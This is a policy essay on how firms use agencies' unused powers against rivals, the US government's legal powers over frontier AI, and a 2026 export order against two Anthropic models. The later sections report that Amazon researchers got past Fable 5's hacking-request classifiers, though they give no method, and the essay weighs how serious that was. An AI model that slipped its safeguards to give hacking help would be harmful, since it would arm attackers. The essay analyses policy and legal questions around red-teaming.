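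The FDA took five and a half years to decide on Genentech's petition. On July 31, 2014, it denied the company's requests, along with two opposing petitions that argued the FDA had no power over the tests. But it agreed with Genentech that it had this authority and good reasons to use it, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA releases long awaited LDT regulatory framework and finalizes companion diagnostics guidance* (2014). In its reply to one of the opposing groups, the FDA (2014) also wrote that it could act against any test whenever it thought public health required this.

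Genentech formally lost, but on the same day the FDA sent Congress its plan to regulate laboratory tests in stages, and the tests Genentech had complained about would be among the first to need approval. These were tests with the same use as an approved "companion diagnostic", a test that doctors need in order to use a particular drug safely and effectively. The FDA may have put them first because they were dangerous, because Genentech had pressed it, or both. It shelved the plan two years later, so neither Genentech nor its rivals found out how much the priority would have affected them.

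### Agencies, city councils and Congress

These two cases do not show that unused powers are unusually easy to capture. The FCC's power over cable was new when broadcasters sought protection from cable, but the agency had regulated broadcasters since the 1930s, knew them well and believed that its job was to build up local television. An agency with no such history might have been less receptive to the complaints, as the FDA was to Genentech's.

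Active regulators are vulnerable too. By the 1980s cable companies were the established firms, and cities were actively using their power to regulate them through franchises. The NTIA, the US government's telecommunications policy office, reported that exclusive franchises were common and that the franchising process had "seriously impeded entry by competitors" and raised costs for subscribers.

A legislature can give an industry more than an agency can. In 1984 Congress freed cable companies from local price controls and, in the same law, barred telephone companies from offering cable where they provided phone service. Within five years, basic cable prices had risen more than four times as fast as consumer prices in general, according to *Cable TV* (Crandall and Furchtgott-Roth, 1996). Congress then moved toward controlling prices again.

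| Where the firm seeks help | What it needs | What it can win | How the public can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency with an unused power | A complaint and a willing official | A restriction on one rival or one kind of product | The agency can reverse itself, or a court can find that it had no power |
| Agency that regulates daily | A long working relationship | Licences, prices and entry rules that favour existing firms | A new rule or new officials |
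| Legislature | A majority and the president's signature | Almost anything the Constitution allows | Another law |

The history of cable suggests that protection from rivals is easier to get through an agency's unused powers than through a law, but less secure. Broadcasters could not get a bill through the Senate in 1959–60, yet they got much of what they wanted from the FCC within a few years. The FCC removed that protection in 1980 without Congress, and the courts allowed it. A firm that wants lasting protection should therefore prefer a law, but the agency is the better route for one that only needs to slow a rival for a year or two while it catches up. In frontier AI, where a few months' lead is valuable, temporary protection may be enough.

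Courts would also be less likely to side with the FCC today, because judges who follow the tobacco and tariff decisions would probably treat its 1959 refusal as evidence that it lacked authority. That should discourage capture through formal rules, but it will do less to prevent capture through a private letter or an order that expires before a judge can rule on it.

### Telling a warning from a self-serving complaint

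Competitors often know more than anyone else about a product's faults, because they have the expertise to test it and a reason to look. An agency that ignored every complaint from a rival would miss real dangers. A company's motive for complaining is therefore a poor test of whether its complaint is right.

A regulator can better judge a company's complaint about a rival by considering whether someone with no stake can check the claim, whether the company wants a remedy that would also bind its own products, and whether the rival had a chance to reply.

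| | Broadcasters against cable | Genentech against laboratory tests |
|---|---|---|
| Independent checks | An FCC examiner studied San Diego and found permanent limits unwarranted | Researchers could compare test results, and found faults in both laboratory tests and approved kits |
| Effect on the complaining company | Restricted only cable systems | Little, since Genentech's business was drugs and test kits already needed FDA review |
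| Support from others | A Senate committee shared the concern | A policy centre agreed, while most laboratory groups objected |
| The rival's chance to reply | In writing, before a temporary restriction that lasted for years | In a public docket, and the FDA denied the petition |

Broadcasters look worse than Genentech in this comparison. Their fear was reasonable, but the FCC kept its San Diego limits after its own examiner had rejected the case for making them permanent. An agency responding honestly to a warning should loosen the restriction after such a finding, or at least explain quickly why it disagrees. Genentech's petition identified a real gap in oversight, but it also unfairly demanded that the FDA punish named competitors before telling them what standard they had to meet.

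If a company reports that a rival's AI model has a dangerous flaw, officials can also try the same attack on the company's own models. If the attack works on them too and the company wants only its rival restricted, the warning may still be true, but the remedy it wants is self-serving. Officials would need to know who had complained. Outsiders usually learn this only from the press, as with Amazon's reported role before the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models.

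A single case seldom shows whether an agency has been captured. A researcher with access to the agency's files could learn more by comparing complaints from competitors with those from customers, doctors or independent testers. If the agency acted on competitors' complaints more often, but later withdrew more of the resulting restrictions for lack of evidence, that would be a strong sign of capture. If restrictions prompted by both kinds of complaint held up equally well, the competitors' complaints would have served the public, whatever the competitors hoped to gain. The comparison requires records of rejected complaints as well as accepted ones, and it would miss unrecorded complaints made by telephone to a senior official.

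### When politicians use the power

Elected officials can also use an agency's power for private ends. On September 15, 1972, President Nixon told two aides that *The Washington Post* would have "damnable, damnable problems" because its owner also held a television station whose licence had to be renewed. Bazelon (1975), then chief judge of the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, quoted the tape in a lecture on broadcasting and called it indicative, though unusual. The FCC seldom refused to renew a licence, but its unused power to refuse was still useful as a threat, since a newspaper's owner could lose a valuable station over reporting that had nothing to do with how the station was run.

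Milder pressure is more common and harder to judge. When the FCC repealed its cable rules in 1980, Commissioner James Quello dissented from the entire decision, partly, he wrote, "to honor specific requests" from senior members of Congress that the FCC consult the relevant committees before changing the rules. Quello also thought that ending syndicated exclusivity was unfair and against the public's long-term interest, so the politicians may only have confirmed what he already believed. Most people would want an agency to listen to Congress, but if the FCC had waited, as these members wanted, broadcasters would have kept their protection for longer without anyone in Congress having to vote for it in public.

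A politician with a grudge may punish a company using a power unrelated to the offence, as Nixon proposed to do with a television licence, whereas a competitor's complaint must usually allege that something is wrong with the product. A mismatch between the power and the offence is useful evidence of retaliation, as are the timing and how officials treated similar companies that had not annoyed them. Courts can weigh such evidence when a company sues. In 2026, a federal judge found that the Pentagon had likely retaliated against Anthropic when it excluded the company as a supply-chain risk, but a company that escapes a restriction because it has pleased the president has no reason to bring a case.

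## Which unused powers the US government holds over AI

Congress has given no agency general authority over frontier models, so officials who want to restrict one have to find a power in a law about something else, such as the old laws on war production, exports, advertising, medicine and radio. In 2024 LawAI examined eleven groups of such laws and concluded that they could not support a full system for tracking and licensing frontier models, though several could support part of one. The table lists the main candidates. Two statutes appear twice because each contains very different powers.

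| Statute | What it might allow | Use on AI so far | Weakest legal point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | Requiring developers to report on training, security and safety tests | Commerce required reports in 2024; President Trump revoked the underlying order in 2025 | Earlier surveys were snapshots of an industry, not permanent reporting |
| Defense Production Act, Title I | Putting government orders first, or deciding who gets scarce chips | The Pentagon threatened Anthropic with the act in February 2026 | Agencies have used it to speed up production, not to restrict or change a product |
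| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Blocking AI deals with foreign parties, or setting conditions on them | Commerce proposed identity checks on foreign cloud customers in 2024 | It needs a foreign threat and exempts "informational materials" |
| Export Control Reform Act | Requiring a licence to send chips or models abroad | Chip controls since 2022, and the June 2026 order against two Anthropic models | It mostly leaves published software alone |
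| Federal Trade Commission Act, section 5 | Suing developers over unfair or deceptive practices | Cases about false claims for AI tools, and a proposed statement on distorted answers | It is unclear when a model's answer, as opposed to an advertisement, deceives anyone |
| Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Requiring evidence before a company sells a health chatbot | Many approvals of specialised AI devices, but no known action against a general-purpose chatbot | It depends on what the maker intends the product for |
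| Communications Act, general powers | Setting a national disclosure standard that overrides state AI laws | The FCC's chairman promised a proceeding | Congress wrote the act for communications by wire and radio |
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Closing or seizing computers in a war or emergency | None | Its wording concerns radio devices that could help navigation |

### Reports on training runs

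Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that presidents could direct industry towards military needs. It has since widened the act's definition of "national defense" several times, and agencies have used the act to get more masks and vaccine supplies. Congress has to renew the act periodically, and the 2019 renewal ran for six years. Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties have turned it into a general-purpose tool for intervening in the economy.

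On October 30, 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act in Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Probably no model had reached that level. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data was a thousand times lower. Companies also had to report any computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second, enough to reach 10^26 in about 12 days at full capacity.

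Developers had to tell the government about their training runs, who held their models' weights, and how those weights were protected. They also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous.

The order did not specify which part of the act it relied on, but LawAI concluded that it was mainly section 705, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the act. Commerce had mostly used the section to survey particular industries, such as suppliers of information technology in a study it finished in 2022. Biden's order called for reports "on an ongoing basis", which was new. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush had objected even to the surveys, saying that collecting such data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of people in business.

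Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some technology lobbyists questioned whether the order was legal. They argued that the act was about production, not restriction, and that AI was not a national emergency. LawAI found these arguments doubtful, and the first doesn't fit the order well, since a duty to report doesn't stop anyone from building a model. A stronger objection would have been that section 705 covers information needed to carry out the act, and a judge might have questioned how a chatbot's safety tests related to national defence production. The government would still have had a fair chance of winning, because in *Morton Salt* the Supreme Court let an agency use an explicit power to require reports in a new and more demanding way.

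Companies were to begin reporting their safety tests in January 2024, according to Boak's *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (2024), and nobody sued over the requirement. The Commerce Department at first gathered the information by survey, without publishing a rule or detailed terms. That September it proposed a rule under which companies would report every quarter. A final rule would have given the industry a text it could read and challenge.

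Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office, before Commerce had finished the rule. Three days later he ordered officials to review every policy and regulation that had come from it (Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* reproduces the order). Section 705 did not change, so another president could demand the reports again. But the first attempt lasted only about a year, and no court ruled on whether the demand was lawful.

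### The threat to compel Anthropic

Biden had used the act to learn whether models were safe, but in February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use it to make Anthropic drop two bans on military use of its model Claude, one on autonomous weapons and the other on mass surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had directed in January that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". He made the threat in the last week of February, when he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

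By that Friday the administration had apparently dropped the threat, and Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead. In *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) point out that the two positions contradict each other, because it made sense to compel Anthropic only if the military could not do without Claude, and to exclude the company only if the military was better off without it.

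Hegseth would probably have relied on Title I, which requires companies to fill the government's priority orders before others. This would have been an odd fit, because Anthropic was already supplying Claude on terms the Pentagon had accepted the previous summer. Commerce's regulations also let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale. Hegseth would have had to argue that the act lets the government rewrite those terms, or even make a company retrain its model.

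Title I also allows the president to allocate "materials, services, and facilities" for national defence. LawAI describes how a president might use this power to create a partial licensing system, by giving scarce chips only to developers that meet safety conditions. No president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, and its scope is uncertain. During the COVID-19 pandemic, agencies used the milder priority power to speed up production of masks and ventilators. LawAI inferred from this that officials were unlikely to attempt anything much more aggressive. Hegseth threatened to, but so far no official has done so.

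Section 708 of the act is less dramatic but may be more useful. It lets companies make voluntary agreements with the president's approval, and gives them a defence against antitrust suits for carrying them out. LawAI suggests that AI developers could use such agreements to share information about dangerous capabilities, or to set a common pace for larger training runs. As with the Federal Reserve's emergency loans, the companies involved would have little reason to challenge the power. Smaller rivals might challenge it, because an agreement among the leading developers could also help those developers stay ahead.

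### Foreign deals and exports

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets presidents investigate, regulate or block transactions that involve foreigners, though the Supreme Court held in February 2026 that it does not authorise tariffs. The president must first declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, but this has not been much of an obstacle. By LawAI's count in 2024, the act was the sole or main basis for 65 of the 71 emergencies declared under the National Emergencies Act of 1976.

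Biden's 2023 order relied on an emergency over foreign cyberattacks that President Obama had declared in 2015. Under the order, Commerce proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report transactions that could help a foreigner train a powerful model for cyberattacks. LawAI observed that this proposal caused much less controversy than the reporting duty for American developers, perhaps because the burden fell on foreign customers.

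A president could go further and require American developers to pass a safety evaluation before they sell subscriptions abroad. The tariff ruling leaves room for this, since Chief Justice Roberts objected that tariffs raise revenue, which a safety evaluation doesn't do. A court could still count it against the government that no president has used the act in a similar way. The act also exempts "informational materials", and it is unclear whether that includes a model's weights.

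LawAI expected Commerce to find new uses for export controls soon, and Commerce did. These controls generally do not cover published software, so a developer can avoid the licence requirement by releasing a model's weights to everyone, which it cannot undo. If Commerce tried to ban publication, it would face the First Amendment objections that cryptographers raised in the 1990s. LawAI thinks the government would have a somewhat better argument for restricting weights than source code, because people can't read weights as they can read code.

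Section 606(c) of the Communications Act lets the president, in a war or national emergency, close or take over devices that emit certain radio waves and could serve as navigational aids beyond five miles. According to LawAI, this could arguably include most of the computers that developers use to train AI. No president has used the section, and a court would be unlikely to let one use it to seize data centres.

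### Deceptive products and medical advice

The FTC has used its existing powers on AI more often than most agencies have. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids deceptive business practices, which are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. In 2023, for example, the FTC accused a company called Automators of exaggerating what its AI tools could do. Section 5 also forbids unfair practices, which cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh.

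LawAI saw the FTC's data security cases as a template for wider use. Congress had passed no general law requiring companies to protect customers' data, so the FTC argued that careless security was an unfair practice. Most of the companies settled and agreed to better security and outside audits. In several cases, they had to delete AI models built on improperly collected data. The FTC could similarly argue that releasing a powerful model without proper safety tests is unfair. It would build up rules one settlement at a time, with little review by judges. But the FTC has little experience with dangers such as weapons development, and a threat to national security is not obviously a consumer protection issue.

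The commission can also demand information from companies without accusing them of wrongdoing. In September 2025 it used this power to ask seven companies about companion chatbots. The power looks like a legally safer way to learn about AI than section 705 of the Defense Production Act, because Congress wrote the commission's power for general studies of business.

The FDA's power over chatbots depends on their intended purpose. Medical devices include products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and the agency has authorised hundreds of AI products on that basis, many of which analyse medical scans. A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression would plausibly count. A general-purpose chatbot is harder to classify, because its developer can say it offers only general information, even though many people ask it about their symptoms. The FDA had the same problem with cigarettes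 until it obtained evidence of what manufacturers knew about nicotine. Records showing that a developer had trained its model on clinical cases, then promoted its skill at diagnosis, might provide similar evidence that the chatbot was intended for medical use.

The 2016 law that took some medical software out of the definition of a device also exempted programs that only encourage a healthy lifestyle. Its exemption for software that gives advice does not cover tools for patients, so that exemption offers a consumer chatbot little protection. The law also helps the FDA answer anyone who cites the 2025 Texas judgment that devices are tangible goods, because Congress would have had little reason to exempt some software if no software could be a device. Even so, requiring approval for each new version of a model that also writes code and poetry would affect far more than medicine, and a court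 might well apply the major questions doctrine.

### The order against state AI laws

While Congress debated AI, states passed their own laws. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which aims to stop states from regulating AI in ways the administration considers excessive (Federal Register, 2025). He gave Commerce 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws, and gave the FTC 90 days to explain when its ban on deception preempts, or overrides, state laws that make models alter "truthful outputs". He told the FCC to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models within 90 days of Commerce's list.

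Commerce and the FTC missed their March 11, 2026 deadline, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). In a proposed policy statement released on July 1, the FTC argued that AI companies have led customers to expect models that try to answer accurately and do what the user asks. A company that secretly steers answers towards another goal, such as an ideological one, may therefore be deceiving its customers. The FTC (2026) said that Colorado's AI law appeared to coerce companies into altering their models' output, and that federal law overrides such a law where they conflict.

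Suppose a developer adjusts a hiring model to recommend men and women at similar rates, for fear of liability under a state discrimination law. The FTC might call that an undisclosed distortion. But if the developer tells customers about the adjustment, it deceives nobody and can obey both state and federal law. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) makes this argument, which is probably the best one against the FTC's theory. It also notes that the FTC could reply that state laws still obstruct federal law by pushing developers into changes that are hard to disclose fully.

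The proposal also does not clearly define terms such as "accuracy" and "ideological objectives." Developers could argue that this violates the First Amendment by giving officials too much freedom to punish answers they dislike. The FTC would probably answer that it was policing misleading commercial claims, which the amendment does not protect. Its experience offers little guidance, since all but one of its examples are hypothetical, according to BCLP's *CTRL + ALT + DECEIVE?* (2026), and the real one concerned ordinary false advertising. The statement was still a proposal in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

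The FCC has done less, and its legal claim is weaker. Congress lets it override state laws that prohibit telecommunications services. Before Trump's order, the FCC asked whether state AI laws might do this, as part of an inquiry about obstacles to building wired networks (Digital Policy Alert, *Federal Communications Commission opened consultation on provisions concerning preemption*). But a law requiring an AI developer to publish its safety policy doesn't prevent anyone from building a network. California's attorney general and 23 others opposed preempting state AI laws this way (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025). The privacy group EPIC (2026) and two allies argued that Congress had never given the FCC such jurisdiction.

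The FCC has some authority over "information services", which the law defines as services offered "via telecommunications". Public Knowledge's *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?* argues that because broadband no longer counts as telecommunications, a chatbot that people reach over broadband may not be an information service. The FCC's defeat over internet providers in January 2025 therefore also weakened its claim over AI.

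FedScoop reported that after Trump signed the order, FCC chairman Brendan Carr told Congress that the agency would open the proceeding the order called for and was "open-minded on where that goes". By June 22 the Commerce Department still had not published its list, which left the FCC "in limbo", according to WLF (2026), a free-market legal foundation. Broadband Breakfast's November review of federal attempts to override state AI laws mentions no FCC proceeding on models.

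The FCC's authority is much clearer over telephone calls. Congress restricted calls that use an artificial voice, whether or not AI produces it. In October 2026 the FCC was considering a conservative group's request to loosen the rules on political robocalls, including those with AI-generated voices, according to Scripps News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026).

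Colorado changed its law without waiting for either commission. The AI company xAI sued the state on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement, and days later the court blocked it. In May the governor signed a narrower law. Legislators had amended the original law before, so the lawsuit may not have been the main cause of the change. Still, the lawsuit quickly gave companies relief from a state law, which neither the FTC nor the FCC had done.

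### What the surveys of existing powers foresaw

LawAI rated how likely the government was to use each power, but declined to estimate how each would fare in court because too much would depend on the details. *Taking Further Agency Action on AI* (Dobbs-Allsopp, Shaw and colleagues, 2024), written for the Center for American Progress and Governing for Impact, two left-leaning policy groups, made more than 80 recommendations. These covered the White House, the labour and education departments, and housing and financial regulators, and mostly called for agencies to control how employers, lenders and landlords use AI. The paper did not analyse the risk of lawsuits, though it called that analysis "a necessary precursor to action".

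They also found that in 2020 the White House budget office had asked agencies to list their own powers over AI, and that only the health department appeared to have answered in detail. That left outsiders to compile much of the list.

CSET offered a method for researchers to apply one sector at a time and tested it on aviation. Its preference for existing powers is easy to defend there, because the Federal Aviation Administration can judge an aircraft's software whether or not it contains AI. That preference helps less with a frontier model that has not yet been put to a particular use, since no aviation or banking regulator is responsible for it. LawAI asked about that gap, so its more pessimistic answer does not really contradict CSET's.

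LawAI's forecasts can be compared with what happened.

| Power | LawAI's expectation in 2024 | Events by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Reasonably likely to see more use on AI | Trump ended the reports; Hegseth threatened compulsion and dropped it |
| Export controls | New uses likely in the near future | A rule on model weights that the government did not enforce, then the June 2026 order |
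| Conditions on federal money | Reasonably likely | Trump used them against "ideological" models and state AI laws |
| FTC | Unlikely to license models, somewhat likely to help track them | Demands for information about companion chatbots, and the proposed statement |
| Section 606(c) | Unlikely | No known use |

LawAI was good at predicting which powers officials would use, but it expected them to have different aims. It imagined a government that attached safety conditions to contracts and grants. Trump instead barred agencies from buying models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas", and told Commerce to withhold some broadband money from states with onerous AI laws. Similarly, Dobbs-Allsopp and colleagues feared that the Supreme Court would end deference to agencies, which it did in 2024, and a year later many of the agencies they had advised had new leaders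 who wanted less regulation. Their readings of the statutes may still be right, but they couldn't predict from the statutes who would hold the powers.

The surveys also missed some powers. LawAI's summary of authorities omits the procurement law that Hegseth used against Anthropic, perhaps because the government had never publicly used it against an American company.

The US now has something close to AI licensing without a licensing law. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on September 29, 2026, the White House announced an order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the industry, and that the vice president praised cooperation over regulation. Two weeks later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described a "de facto" licensing system whose terms the administration had not published, so outsiders could not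 tell which models it covered.

LawAI came closest to anticipating the 2026 system when it wrote that voluntary agreements under section 708 could produce a "pseudo-licensing regime". The system may be less voluntary than its name suggests. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official and member of Trump's task force on super intelligence, has vowed to use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. A developer that doubts the system's legal basis therefore also has to consider what the government might do to it under a different law.

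## The June 2026 export order against two Anthropic models

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that disclaimed any plan to license frontier models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department required a licence for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Commerce did not violate the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) by turning to export law. Under that order, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But the disclaimer covers only that section, and a later clause preserves the powers that agencies hold under other laws. The order also gives companies no right to enforce it in court. A developer who had read the disclaimer as a promise that no agency would impose such a requirement would have been badly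 wrong.

The June 2 order asked agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. A developer could ask whether a model it was building counted as a "covered frontier model", let the government test the model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, and help officials choose those partners. The director of the NSA would decide which models qualified, using a classified test of their hacking ability. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that Trump had scrapped a 90-day version after industry leaders complained that it would slow American AI relative to China's.

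### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released both models on June 9. They share one underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 was for everyone, so Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests related to hacking. The company had told the government about the launch several times. People close to Anthropic said officials either did not object or approved.

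Officials had other reasons to be uneasy. They had approved a list of 111 organisations that would get access to the first Mythos model, and Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of ties to China. The NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable's release. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) attributes this account to *The Washington Post*.

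Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to an Anthropic source cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the government called Anthropic at 1 p.m. the next day and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down.

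The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before Anthropic provided either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), and it threatened criminal and civil penalties. The requirement also covered foreigners inside the United States, because export law treats giving them controlled technology as a "deemed export" to their home country. Anthropic so had to shut out its own foreign engineers, some of whom it might have needed to fix the problem. The company could not check its customers' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. nobody could use either model.

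The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions in two steps. On June 26 it let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees, but Fable stayed offline. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On June 30 he lifted the licence requirement for both models, and Fable returned the next day.

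*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three commitments by Anthropic on which Lutnick based the June 30 decision. The company would look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. The terms for lifting the order also covered models that Anthropic had not yet built, whereas the original order had covered two models.

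### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick's letter cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets Commerce inform a company that it needs a licence when an export poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

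These provisions could cover Fable only if the model was "technology", which the statute defines as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item. Mayer Brown points out that the letter never identified that other item. The regulations list "models" among the forms technology can take, but the word dates from 1996 or earlier, so it is very unlikely to have meant a chatbot.

Commerce also had to treat remote use of a model as an export or a "release". This was probably the weakest part of its case. A customer who uses Fable sends a question over the internet and gets an answer, while the model's weights stay on a server. Commerce had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies relied on those opinions, and the department still had them on its website.

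Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds two difficulties. In a 2016 rule, Commerce explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The regulations also exclude from the deemed-export rule object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, although a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. Commerce might have replied that foreign companies can copy a model through "distillation", training their own model on a huge number of its answers. Anthropic itself has complained about this. But if the chance of reverse engineering does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the chance of distillation should make access to a chatbot one.

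The law professor Alan Rozenshtein suggested a better theory. An answer from Fable does leave the server, and it might count as technology if someone needs it to develop or use an item that the regulations already control, such as software for cyberattacks. But Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, acknowledged that this theory justifies controlling only dangerous answers. To defend a ban on all foreign use, the government would have had to show that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop those answers. A court would then have had to decide how well the filters worked, which was what the two sides disagreed about.

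The order was also too broad. Section 744.22 deals with military intelligence in particular countries, yet the order covered a Canadian programmer and a British safety researcher. A hostile agency could plausibly open its account through a front company in a friendly country, but that is a better argument for identity checks than for locking out Anthropic's own staff.

Finally, Commerce may have skipped a required procedure. On June 18 two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that section 4817(b)(2) sets out for identifying an emerging technology. Their letter, Members of Congress' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), requested an answer by June 26. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review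 and that "is informed" letters did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). That answer is reasonable for section 744.22, since the purpose of such letters is speed, but less convincing for section 4817, which has its own process.

When Lutnick sent his letter, a bill to extend export controls to remote use was already pending in Congress. The House had passed it, as the Remote Access Security Act, in January 2026. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that Commerce needed more authority. But a bill that one chamber has passed is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018, and the Supreme Court has ruled both ways on whether an agency's need for new legislation counts against the agency. The three advisory opinions would hurt Commerce's case more, because they show that it long held the opposite reading.

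Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible", while Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". They may differ partly because Rozenshtein was writing before the public had seen which provisions Commerce relied on. The blanket ban would probably have failed in court, although judges' caution about national security makes that uncertain. An order limited to the model's weights, or to users connected with the listed countries, would have stood a much better chance.

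Other laws would not have helped much. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act reaches remote services more easily, since the Treasury already uses it to restrict some cloud services to Russia, but its exemption for informational materials might cover a chatbot's answers. Commerce could also have used a temporary category in its control list for newly sensitive items, as Mayer Brown recommends for the future, but it would then have had to publish technical limits that applied to every developer.

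### How serious the flaw was

The administration argued that Anthropic had a dangerous product and would not withdraw it. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump and formerly the White House's "AI czar", wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards, which made a "cyber weapon" usable. Officials said they had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model and that it refused. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official who called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours". Another official said the government had left other companies' models alone because none was as capable as Mythos.

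Anthropic answered that the flaw was narrow. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the technique had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable had in the work described in Amazon's report. Fable had also shown how to exploit one of them, and all eight models that Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

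Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake, but outside experts who saw Amazon's report mostly agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the research. Andrew Morris, founder of GreyNoise Intelligence, thought the information was "still a long way from dangerous", according to GeekWire. The government has published no evidence to the contrary.

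Anthropic's comparison shows that other models could do what Amazon got Fable to do, but it doesn't address a worry officials may have had about what someone would get Fable to do next. A technique that unlocks a harmless task could be the first step towards one that unlocks the abilities Anthropic itself had considered too dangerous to release. Anthropic replied that it had deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that this technique had only unlocked requests within that margin. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable without finding a "universal" bypass, one that would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities, though the company expected that someone would eventually find one. Neither side had good evidence on how much a small failure should worry a regulator about a large one.

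Accounts differ on whether Anthropic refused to fix the flaw. An administration official told Axios that the government had spent hours early on Friday trying to get the company to pull the model. Anthropic's side said the first warning was a call at 1 p.m. that gave no details of the threat. In both accounts, Anthropic argued about the danger instead of switching the models off when officials first asked. But 90 minutes is not nearly enough time to repair a model, though it is enough to switch one off.

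The repair was a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses harmless requests from programmers more often. According to Anthropic, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's testers thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had led Commerce to act.

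### Amazon's warning

At the July hearing, Kessler would not confirm that Jassy had raised the alarm. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Less than a day passed between Jassy's call to Bessent and the government's ultimatum, so any new evaluation must have been hurried. The NSA's earlier push for controls makes Kessler's answer more believable, since officials had been worrying about Mythos for weeks and Amazon's report may only have prompted them to act when they did.

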